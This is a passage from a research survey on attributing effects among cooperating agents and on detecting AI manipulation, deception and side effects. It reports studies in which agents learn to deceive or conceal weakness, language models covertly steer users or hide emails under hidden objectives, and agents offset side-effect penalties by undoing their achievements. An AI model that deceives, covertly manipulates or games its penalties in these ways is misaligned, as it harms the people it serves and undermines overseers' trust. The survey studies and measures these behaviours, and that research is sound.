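The four average rates in the table don't depend on that choice, but in general even average agent-specific effects are not identifiable. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove this for outcomes more than one step after the action, and it holds even with experimental data. Calculating the effect requires knowing how the state immediately after the action responds, under the same noise, to both the action under study (for world 1) and the reference action (for world 3). No real run shows both responses. The problem doesn't arise in the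 robot example because A's parking always blocks the aisle, so noise doesn't affect that state.

Statisticians meet the same obstacle whenever a treatment changes a variable that affects both a later response and the outcome. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) describes interventional effects, which avoid this obstacle. The analyst draws B's response at random from the responses that parking typically produces, instead of using the response B would have given in this same case. The resulting parts add up to a substitute for the average total effect. A designer can use them to compare policies, but not to explain a particular crash.

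Triantafyllou and colleagues instead assume noise monotonicity. Each variable's possible values must have an order in which a higher noise value never moves the variable down, whatever values its direct causes take. If the analyst knows this order, counterfactual agent-specific effects are identifiable. The assumption holds for the robots with a single damage number but not for those with independent damage numbers.

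They also prove that a noise-monotonic model can reproduce the probabilities of any multi-agent Markov decision process. The assumption is therefore consistent with any data from such a process, so the data can't be used to confirm it.

The choice of order makes no difference for a variable with two values, such as damaged or undamaged, but it can change the answer for a variable with three. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives a small example. From state 0, a system moves to state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. On a recorded run, it went from state 0 to state 1. How likely is it that the system would have moved to state 0 if it had started that step in state 1?

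| Assumption | Probability of moving to state 0 |
|---|---|
| None beyond the data | Anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Gumbel-max, a widely used causal model | 0.35 |
| The two assumptions of Lally and colleagues | 0.40 |
| Noise monotonicity, order 0, 1, 2 | 0.25 |
| Noise monotonicity, order 1, 0, 2 | 1 |
| Noise monotonicity, order 0, 2, 1 | 0 |

The last three rows follow from the definition. With the order 0, 1, 2, for example, the recorded move means the noise lay between 0.3 and 0.7. From state 1, noise below 0.4 leads to state 0, so the probability of reaching state 0 is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

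Lally and colleagues object to the Gumbel-max answer because it makes state 2 more likely than usual, even though the system could have moved there on the recorded run and didn't. One of their assumptions rules this out, and they compute the range of answers across all the causal models that remain. Their method covers a single decision-maker, but an auditor of several agents could report a range in the same way.

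### The Graph and Sepsis simulations

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested their method in two simulations. In one, called Graph, six agents cross a network of 13 nodes and succeed if two of them arrive at each of the three final nodes. The most reliable agent moves at random 5% of the time and the least reliable 30%. From 500 failed runs, the researchers kept the 854 alternative actions that would have given at least a 75% chance of success. They had written the simulation's equations themselves, so they could compare each estimate with the correct value.

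The estimates remained fairly accurate, especially for small effects, when the assumed probabilities of random moves in the agents' policies were off by up to 0.05. A wrong order for the three moves (up, down and straight) could cause large errors, but the exact reverse of the correct order caused only small ones. Reversing the order leaves every counterfactual unchanged because it only counts the noise from the other end, so these small errors presumably came from sampling.

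In Sepsis, an AI and a simulated clinician treat a patient described by four vital signs and whether they have diabetes. Each round, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation, and the clinician accepts or overrides it. A trust setting controls how often the clinician accepts. The AI learned in a version of the simulator that exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics and understated the benefit of the blood-pressure drugs, which gave the clinician a reason to override the AI. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital earlier.

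The researchers took 100 failed runs at each trust level and kept 9,197 alternative actions with at least a 0.8 chance of saving the patient. Even at a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of the AI's actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. Much of the apparent effect of a better recommendation would therefore have travelled through the clinician's response. This rate applies to actions selected for their large total effects, not to ordinary recommendations.

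As trust rose, the average clinician-specific effect fell, reaching zero when the clinician accepted everything. The path-specific effect stayed positive even then, which is the error predicted by the two-round example. These patterns also held under five other randomly chosen sets of orders, which is reassuring about the averages. But the researchers couldn't check the individual values, because the true equations for Sepsis were unknown. The order did matter in Graph, where they could check those values.

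### Dividing the total among agents and states

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, generalise the sum that worked for the robots:

total effect = effect through all agents' later actions − reverse state effect

The reverse state effect is the change in expected outcome from switching the original action back in the world with the alternative action, while keeping everyone's later actions fixed so that only the environment responds. The total effect equals the effect through later actions minus this reverse state effect. The formula holds in every model because its proof only adds and subtracts the expected outcome of the mixed world. For the robots, this gives 0.15 = 0.14 − (−0.01).

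The main example is a failed sepsis treatment. At step 10, the clinician accepted a recommendation that included ventilation. Giving a blood-pressure drug instead would have had about a 0.82 probability of saving the patient. Of this, 0.374 comes from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 0.446 from how the patient's state would have changed. The 0.374 is the probability of saving the patient if the treatment at step 10 had stayed the same but the AI and the clinician had then acted as they would have after the drug.

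To divide the agents' part, Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among those who produced it. Agent j's share is

φ_j = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [E(S ∪ {j}) − E(S)]

where n is the number of agents, S ranges over all groups that exclude j, |S| is the size of the group, and E(S) is the effect through that group. In other words, add the agents one at a time, note how much the effect changes when j joins, and average over every possible order. Suppose that parking sends both B and a third robot, C, up the ramp, and that damage occurs only if both are there. Neither has an effect alone. If their joint effect is 0.2, each gets 0.1.

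The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing an effect among agents that has these four properties: the shares add up to the whole effect, an agent that never changes the effect gets nothing, agents that always change it equally get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on the changes it makes and never falls when those changes grow. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies the same rule to the steps of a run instead of the agents.

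In a test on 8,728 alternative actions in Sepsis, the sum of the separate effects through the AI and the clinician differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares always added up to the joint effect, but they do so by construction, so this doesn't show that the division is fair. The shares also don't account for norms, so B and C get equal shares even if B followed its instructions and C broke them.

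For the failed treatment, the published figures imply an effect of about 0.22 through the AI's later recommendations and 0.16 through the clinician's own later decisions. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who couldn't have predicted the AI's responses might bear only 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10.

They divide the state's part differently, according to how much knowing the noise at each step would reduce uncertainty about the effect. Nearly all of it went to the patient's state at step 13. This helps decide which state to investigate, but it measures uncertainty rather than the size of an effect, so a state that changed the outcome with complete certainty would get no share.

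In another experiment, a language model acted as a planner, giving instructions to two trained robots that collected and delivered objects. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object although the planner had told it to take a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to the green delivery point. Yet the planner's share of the effect was zero, and all of the effect attributed to agents was assigned to that robot's own later moves. The planner can't move anything itself, so changing its instructions while holding the robots' moves fixed leaves the reward unchanged.

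This is a serious limitation for teams of language models, because many of the models act only by sending messages. If a dispatcher saw A park and ordered B up the ramp, the method would assign the whole 0.14 to B and nothing to the dispatcher. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related argument that keeping or removing a set of agents doesn't fully define what each one contributed, because agents reuse and transform one another's messages.

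The simulations show that the calculations behave sensibly when their inputs are right, but not whether anyone could obtain those inputs for a deployed system. The researchers knew every agent's policy and the probabilities of every change in the patient's state. They also assumed independent noise, and a symptom that only the clinician notices could violate that assumption. The simulated clinician's trust was the same in every state, and no policy changed during a run. The Graph simulation had six agents and the Sepsis simulation had two. Dividing an effect exactly among many more agents would take a lot of computation, because the number of possible groups doubles with each added agent.

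### Measurements on language-model agents

Apart from that planner, published uses of agent-specific effects with language models are hard to find. One obstacle is inferring the noise. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) show in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* how inferring the random numbers behind each draw can fail. In their example, an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual is what it would have done on meeting a lion, where option 2 means facing the lion. Inference from tokens makes option 2 more likely because the agent chose "2" before, even though that choice was cautious. They propose classifying actions by meaning, such as cautious or bold, and inferring the noise at that level. This gave more consistent counterfactuals in their tests on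 a text game and two writing tasks, but the user has to decide which meanings matter.

Another approach avoids the question by freezing what happens later. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, varies one step of an agent's run while pinning all later steps to their recorded actions, which gives the step's direct effect. The rest of the total effect is mediated by later steps. Mahale tried this on a constructed chain in which a tool call copies the result of a retrieval step 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, and found several ways to go wrong:

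- When the retrieval result changes, the pinned tool call is one that the system would have produced only 10% of the time. The direct effect then describes a very unusual run.
- On the runs where the tool call reverses the result, the direct and mediated effects cancel exactly. The retrieval's total effect is zero, although its direct effect has a size of 0.25.
- In a variant with opposing effects, the total was 0.30, the direct effect −0.10 and the mediated effect 0.40. The "share mediated" was therefore 133%, which makes it useless for ranking steps.

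Mahale published a plan for a test on a live system but had no such system to run it on. Shah measures only total effects and leaves direct effects for later work, because it is hard to use the same noise in two versions of a conversation once they diverge. The C3 method, described in the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), likewise keeps the earlier history fixed, varies one agent's message, and measures everything that follows.

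Researchers can separate the routes without any assumption about noise by controlling what each agent sees. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) arranged three commercial models in a chain and asked each whether voters should recall a Taiwanese official. All three models had the same official evidence. Only the first also saw ten social-media comments, mostly favouring recall, so the comments could reach the later models only through the first model's message.

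When only the first agent saw the comments, it moved 0.171 towards recall on a scale from −1 to +1, the second agent moved 0.105 and the third 0.078. When all three agents saw the comments, the later two moved a further 0.032 on average. Most of the shift in the later agents therefore didn't require them to see the comments.

The explanations influenced the later agents more than the verdicts did. The later agents shifted from the stance they took on the evidence alone by an average of 0.097 when they received both, 0.067 when they received only the explanation, and 0.021 when they received only the verdict and a confidence score. Yet only 4.9% of the first agent's explanations repeated a claim from the comments, so an auditor searching the messages for those claims would have missed nearly all of the influence. The study covers 32 cases on one political question, and it measures changes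 in opinion, not harm.

When researchers don't control which content each agent sees, they have to rely on associations. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) counted how often each agent received a persuader's content directly and how often it received that content through another agent. Relayed content was generally less strongly associated with changes in belief than direct content, but the two associations were about equally strong for one side's content in networks of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents. Monitoring only the agents assigned to persuade would therefore miss a possible route of influence. But an agent's existing beliefs might affect both what its peers relay to it and how its opinion changes, so these associations don't show how much of the change was caused by relaying.

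## Telling manipulation from ordinary influence

Suppose robot A can send B a message that the aisle is blocked, and B responds as it would to a parked robot, by taking the ramp 80% of the time. An experiment that varies the message will show the same effect on B's route whether the message is a true, useful warning or a false one that looks like manipulation. Separating the causal paths doesn't help, because in both cases the whole effect passes through B's response. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing something about A's reasons and what B knew, as well as the size of the effect.

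### Four features of manipulation

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation, even between people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features that definitions draw on in different combinations:

- Incentive: influencing the person raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective.
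- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: the influence leaves the person worse off.

A system with an incentive to manipulate won't necessarily do so, because training may never produce the behaviour that would be rewarded. An incentive isn't necessary either, since a language model can learn manipulative phrasing from novels and web pages without any reward for influencing the reader.

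Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree. By this standard, a robot that openly parks in B's way isn't manipulating B. But covertness is hard to measure. Asking people whether a system tried to change them may prompt them to say yes, and so few people understand how recommender systems work that almost any recommender could count as covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

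Whether manipulation must be harmful is also disputed. Making donation the default on an organ-donor form greatly increases registrations, because people tend to leave defaults alone. One could call this beneficial manipulation, or say that it does harm by bypassing deliberation. Falsehood isn't on the list because true statements can manipulate too. For example, someone could try to keep a friend off a flight by mentioning recent plane crashes.

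### Whether manipulation can be unintended

Designers can build a manipulative system without meaning to. A recommender rewarded for viewing time might learn to draw people into long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent so many hours on them. It is harder to say whether a system must itself intend anything to count as manipulative.

Carroll and colleagues cite accounts of manipulation that require intent and accounts that do not. The philosopher Daniel Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how, without necessarily being aware of any intention to manipulate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues leave intent out of their definition for language agents, which depends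 on whether the human's response benefits the system and whether the system bypassed the human's reasoning. They acknowledge that this definition may be too broad, because it could cover a story that plays on the reader's emotions.

Recent work on language models has mostly avoided the question of intent. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from that user. This definition requires an objective but not a mental state. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) say that a model manipulates when it distorts, withholds or structures information in a way that undermines an informed decision, and they make no claims about what the model intends.

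The main argument for requiring intent is that a definition without it includes accidents. A system that is still exploring may once, at random, try an action that is covert, harmful and rewarded, and calling this manipulation seems too loose. The practical argument against requiring intent is that researchers don't agree on how to measure it. The law also varies by country. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* concerns a ban on techniques used "purposefully", which would be hard to apply without some test of intent.

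An auditor can search for covert, harmful influence without settling this dispute. Intent matters more for choosing a repair. If A adapts its messages to get B out of the aisle, blocking one false message may lead A to find another. If A copied the message from its training data, retraining on better data may be enough.

### A causal test of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test of intention that needs no theory of mental states. An agent intended an outcome if, had that outcome been certain anyway, some alternative would have been just as good for the agent. For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, destroying Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew it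 would happen, because he would still have wanted the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

Formally, let π be the policy the agent chose, π̂ an alternative, and Y the outcomes in question. The agent intended Y if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed at the values it takes under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. The second condition keeps side effects out of Y. The definition also fixes outcomes only on as many runs as the inequality needs, so an agent can't intend something that would have happened whatever it did.

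In the first version of the parked robot, A gains when B leaves the aisle, and parking earns A 8.2 points on average. If A didn't park but B still behaved as if A had, A would earn 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. This is more than 8.2, so A intends B to leave. A doesn't intend this in the 10% of runs when B would have taken the ramp anyway, and it doesn't intend the damage. In the second version, where parking only saves loading time, holding B's route fixed makes no difference to A's reward, so A drives B away unintentionally.

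Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same path in the diagram as an instrumental control incentive. An agent has such an incentive when it could gain by controlling something, whereas intention depends on why the agent chose its policy. When A loses 3 points by parking, it has an incentive to move B but doesn't park, so it has no intention to move B.

Lawyers call this direct intent. Indirect intent also covers side effects the agent knew were almost certain, so it would include Alice's car. An auditor who reports only direct intent could clear an agent that foresaw the damage and went ahead.

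### The defender who hides weakness

Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli built a definition of deception on this idea in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as three conditions. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the proposition and it is false, and
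3. S does not believe it.

Under the behavioural definition used here, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

In their example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. S knows which, but T doesn't. S either defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T scores 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. S scores 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. T's policy is to attack only if S retreats. The average scores for S follow from these numbers:

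| S's policy | Score when strong | Score when weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak, with T certain not to attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Always defending beats the honest policy by 0.1, so S always defends. If T were certain not to attack, the honest policy would be better, so S intends to prevent the attack. When S is weak, T acts as it would if it had seen that S was strong, so T falsely believes that S is strong. S therefore deceives T, whose average score falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

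One objection is that S has not misled T about the odds. S always defends, so seeing it defend gives T no information, and T is right to keep believing that S is strong with probability 0.9. S has hidden its weakness rather than convinced T of a falsehood. The third condition is also easy to meet. Because S defends whether it is strong or weak, it has no belief about its own strength under the behavioural definition. The definition of deception therefore covers concealment as well as lying, which may suit a safety audit but is broader than ordinary usage.

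A false message in the warehouse fits the ordinary idea of manipulation better. Suppose A drives freely through the aisle while telling B that it is blocked. If sending the message carries no penalty, A earns 9.2 by lying and 6.4 by staying silent. Silence would also earn 9.2 if B were certain to respond as if the aisle were blocked. All three conditions hold. B's damage rate rises from 0.07 to 0.21, almost as high as when A actually parks.

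### Training agents not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways to prevent deception in training. The first applies Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective, training S as if its action couldn't affect T's decision. The second, shielding, starts from a policy known to be honest. Whenever training produces a better policy, the program checks it for deception in every possible situation and adopts it only if it finds none.

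Without shielding or the path-specific objective, S learned to deceive. In the game of strength and weakness, both methods led S to the best honest policy. In a second game, T must guess a number from 0 to 2 that only S can see. S scores when T guesses correctly, but in 10% of cases it would score more if T guessed a particular wrong number. Shielding again led S to the best honest policy. With the path-specific objective, S learned nothing, because influencing T was the only way for S to score.

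So removing all reward for influence also removes the reward for telling the truth. Shielding avoids this, but it needs an honest policy to start from, and checking every situation is feasible only in small problems. Both games last one step and can be solved by hand, and T's policy stayed fixed throughout.

### Habits and hidden beliefs

Now suppose S defends out of habit and would keep defending even if T couldn't attack. T still loses 0.1 on average, but whether S deceives T depends on which version of the intention test one applies. If S's utility is the score in the table, the inequality holds and S intends to prevent the attack. But Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome only if it changes its policy once that outcome is certain. Under this version, S doesn't intend to prevent the attack, so it doesn't deceive T. Ward and colleagues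 prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses optimally in every altered situation and changes its policy only for a strict gain, but a habitual defender doesn't meet these conditions.

Retraining fresh copies of S against a T that never attacks can show where the habit of always defending came from. If the copies learn to retreat when weak, the reward for avoiding attacks produced the habit. If they still always defend, the habit has another cause, perhaps examples they imitated.

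The behavioural version is also the one to use when nobody can read an agent's beliefs. Ward and colleagues applied it to published experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far end. When researchers put the coin in front of it, the agent still headed for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

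The researchers also tried the test on GPT-4, an early OpenAI model. Told to make a user say "banana", it dropped hints about yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana and continued when the user mentioned an apple, as expected if it intended the user to say "banana". The test gave a misleading result in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, the refusal implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence made the model recognise what it was translating, or gave more weight to its training to avoid harm.

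This is a general difficulty with language models, because a sentence that makes an outcome certain also changes the information the model has about the situation. A control would help, such as a prompt that mentions C-4 without suggesting that the user already knows how to make it. Each GPT-4 example is a single conversation with one wording, so the examples illustrate the method but don't measure how often it works.

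### Comparing preferences with a reference

Some influence changes what a person wants without necessarily giving them a false belief. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) looks for such influence by comparing a user's preferences under a recommender with the user's initial preferences, and with the preferences the same user would have developed if the recommendations were random.

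The comparison starts from the items that the user chooses under the recommender. Write x_t for the item chosen at step t, u_t for the user's preferences at that point, and u_t^ref for the reference preferences. The measure of the shift is

D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^ref]

where each product is the value of the item according to those preferences. D is large when the user now enjoys items that they would not have enjoyed under the reference.

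Carroll and colleagues tested the measure on simulated users, whom they made more predictable, and so easier to engage, if their preferences drifted to certain places. One kind of recommender maximised immediate engagement and another maximised engagement over the long term. They trained each kind with and without a penalty for shifting preferences. Their published scores give these values of D:

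| Recommender | Engagement | D, compared with random recommendations | D, compared with initial preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | 8.58 | 7.57 |
| Short-term, penalty | 6.20 | 3.10 | 2.59 |
| Long-term, penalty | 5.28 | 0.71 | −0.93 |

Planning ahead more than doubled the shift, and the penalty removed most of it but reduced engagement somewhat. Because the penalty used the same references as the evaluation, the last row shows that a recommender can learn to satisfy the measure but doesn't establish that the measure captures what matters.

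Real preferences also can't be observed directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer them from users' past choices, assuming a known rule that links preferences to choices. For the long-term recommender without a penalty, the model estimated D at 3.53 instead of 8.58. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, so its estimates were more useful for choosing between designs than for judging how much one design changes people.

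The choice of reference is contested here, as is the choice of default action in measuring harm. If the reference is a person's initial preferences, all change is suspect, including what they learn from reading the news. Random recommendations are an odd stand-in for having no recommender, and people might become more polarised under them too. In their 2023 paper on definitions, Carroll and colleagues list other options, such as posts in date order, a competitor's system, or no platform at all. Choosing among these is partly a political decision, because it determines which changes count as natural.

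Asking people what they want doesn't fully resolve this. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes decision problems in which the system can change a person's reward function, so the person may judge the same action differently before and after the change. A user might object in advance to spending four hours a day on a platform but approve of it afterwards. If only the later judgement counts, a system can win approval by changing the user's preferences.

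For a learning agent such as B, the equivalent test is to repeat its training with and without A's parking. The result also depends on the reference.

### Tests the target can run

The methods described so far rely on an outsider to check for manipulation. An agent that suspects it is being manipulated usually has only its own observations, and may be unable to work out what a more sophisticated opponent is doing. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an agent can still notice that something is wrong.

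In each round of a 12-round game, a sender offers to share one unit of money, and if the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The receiver assumes that the sender is either choosing offers at random or is one of two simple types that will raise a low offer after a rejection. Rejecting a random sender's offers is pointless, since it doesn't change later offers. A deceptive sender exploits this by opening with a fairly high offer, which neither simple type would make. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and accepts the later ones, most of which are very low. Further evidence doesn't correct the mistake, because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. The deceptive sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

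Alon and colleagues give the receiver two further checks:

- Typical behaviour: the receiver simulates many sequences of offers from each type it knows and compresses them with gzip, a standard file-compression program. If the real sequence compresses much more or much less than the simulated ones, it is too repetitive or too varied for that type.
- Expected reward: the receiver compares its total earnings with what it would have earned from each type in simulation.

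If no known type passes both checks, the receiver rejects every later offer. This hurts both sides, so a deceiver that can foresee the rejection has a reason to behave better. With one choice of settings, the checks cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

The deceiver in these simulations knew how the checks worked, so it varied its offers and kept the total just high enough to pass. Random offers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 average 0.5, so a receiver who accepts them all expects 6 units over 12 rounds, and 95% of the time it will get between about 3.9 and 8.1. If the receiver checked only whether the final total fell within that range, a deceiver could hand over about 3.9 units and keep 8.1.

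Tighter limits leave a deceiver less room but cause more false alarms. Strict settings led the receiver to break off with senders that were in fact random, and some settings cut its own earnings against a deceiver by more than half. An alarm doesn't establish deception, since the receiver's model of honest senders may be wrong. If the reward check is tuned to detect only losses, it misses manipulation that benefits the target. In Vaid's experiments, an agent that copied a teammate's accepted cheat passed the tests, so such a check would have found no loss.

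### Covert persuasion of people

Experiments on people show how much covertness can weaken persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and let people use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

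The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point effect is not distinguishable from zero (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), though the covert arguments' effect on the full attitude scale just reached statistical significance.

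Part of the reason is that the chatbot had few openings. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the platform. But even among people whom the covert arguments reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

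The comparison somewhat favours open persuasion, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. In a separate test on the same platform, a chatbot's praise of social media moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times the covert effect.

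Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was trying to persuade them and that it felt biased, and they were less willing to recommend it. They also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive content. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could detect it by sending the same prompts repeatedly and checking whether the answers change.

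Results are less reassuring when the hidden goal bears on a decision the user is making. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an earlier experiment by Sabour and others, in which chatbots with hidden objectives but no instructions on tactics steered users towards harmful financial and emotional choices. Teams of AI agents may be closer to this case because they continually exchange messages about the task, so a manipulative agent wouldn't have to wait for an opportunity.

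### Manipulation between AI agents

Few studies have measured manipulation between AI agents directly. The broadest so far is by Zaman and colleagues, who ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings. They varied whether the instructions forbade or permitted manipulation, how large the reward for success was, and how much manipulation would help. In four of the settings, the other parties were also language models:

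- Two agents split 100 tokens in proportion to how much each says the tokens are worth to it.
- One agent argues for a false claim before three jurors, against an opponent arguing for the truth.
- Six agents decide how much to pay into a common fund.
- A committee member with a secret tie to one candidate helps rate four of them.

In one of the other two settings, a seller answered a scripted buyer's questions. In the other, an assistant sorted a fictional user's email under a hidden instruction that discouraged passing on messages about a certain topic.

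A model's manipulation ranking in one setting barely predicted its ranking in another. The average rank correlation between pairs of settings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation, and four of the ten pairs had negative correlations. The model that manipulated the most in the debates also manipulated the least when acting as a seller. An auditor therefore can't certify an agent as non-manipulative from one test.

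The causes also varied with the type of manipulation. Instructions and rewards had the most influence when manipulation meant misstating one's plans or acting against someone's interests. When it meant distorting facts, the biggest factor was how much of an obstacle the truth was. Zaman and colleagues found this pattern in five settings and correctly predicted it for the sixth, the email task. With so few settings, though, the difference between the two groups could still be due to chance (p = 0.106).

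They also conclude that telling a model about an incentive has no effect unless the rules of the task change. The email results don't fully support this. The average response to stated incentives was small only because four of the models barely reacted. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded about as strongly to the incentive as to explicit permission. Claude Opus 4.7 hid almost no messages under any instructions, while Llama 3.3 70B hid about a fifth of them even when told never to let the topic affect its choices.

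Most of these scores describe the manipulator's behaviour rather than its effect on others. In the common-fund game, the score is how much an agent keeps for itself, which could be plain selfishness. In the committee, the score is the bias in the agent's private ratings before the discussion, when the agent can't yet have influenced anyone. Only the debate score records a change in the targets' beliefs, and there the jurors' starting opinions mattered about four times as much as any other factor. The committee members also gave final ratings after the discussion. Researchers could measure how much a hidden interest changes other agents' decisions by giving the secret tie to a randomly chosen half of the committees and comparing the neutral members' final ratings between the two halves.

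## Measuring side effects, including those no single agent causes

All the tests so far start from an outcome someone has chosen to watch, such as B's route, damage to B or a juror's opinion. A side effect is a change that the agent's objective neither rewards nor penalises, so often nobody has thought to watch for it. For example, a robot sent to carry a box across a room may break a vase that its designers forgot to mention. Researchers therefore look for side effects by comparing the whole state of the world with a baseline that represents how things would be without the agent's interference. Choosing this baseline is like choosing the default action in a definition of harm, and it is harder when other agents are also changing the world.

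### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turn the comparison into a penalty. At each step, the agent receives

r(s_t, a_t) − β × d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the reward for the agent's task, s_{t+1} is the state after its action, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state, d measures the distance between the two states, and β weights the penalty. With a suitable β, a robot will walk around a vase to avoid the penalty but will still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

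The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works well if nothing moves except the agent. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that loses points for any lasting departure from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. The trained agent did so with two of the three distance measures they tried, whereas an agent with no penalty mostly left the dish alone. In a warehouse, the same penalty would give A a reason to stop other robots from shipping anything.

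Another baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline also penalizes the agent for its own achievements. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent kept losing points while the vase was intact. With most versions of the penalty, it learned to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. An agent can also be penalized for what other agents do as a result of its actions. If A delivers a pallet and C unpacks it, the unpacking would not have happened if A had done nothing, so A could reduce its penalty by getting in C's way.

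The third option, stepwise inaction, compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. This penalizes each action only once, so the agent has no reason to undo it later. But if the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks several steps later, the baseline by then also contains the broken vase, so the comparison misses the damage. The designer therefore has to simulate both states forward, with the agent idle, and compare the two futures.

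Even this can fail, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. Suppose an agent has to open a door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent loses points for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it.

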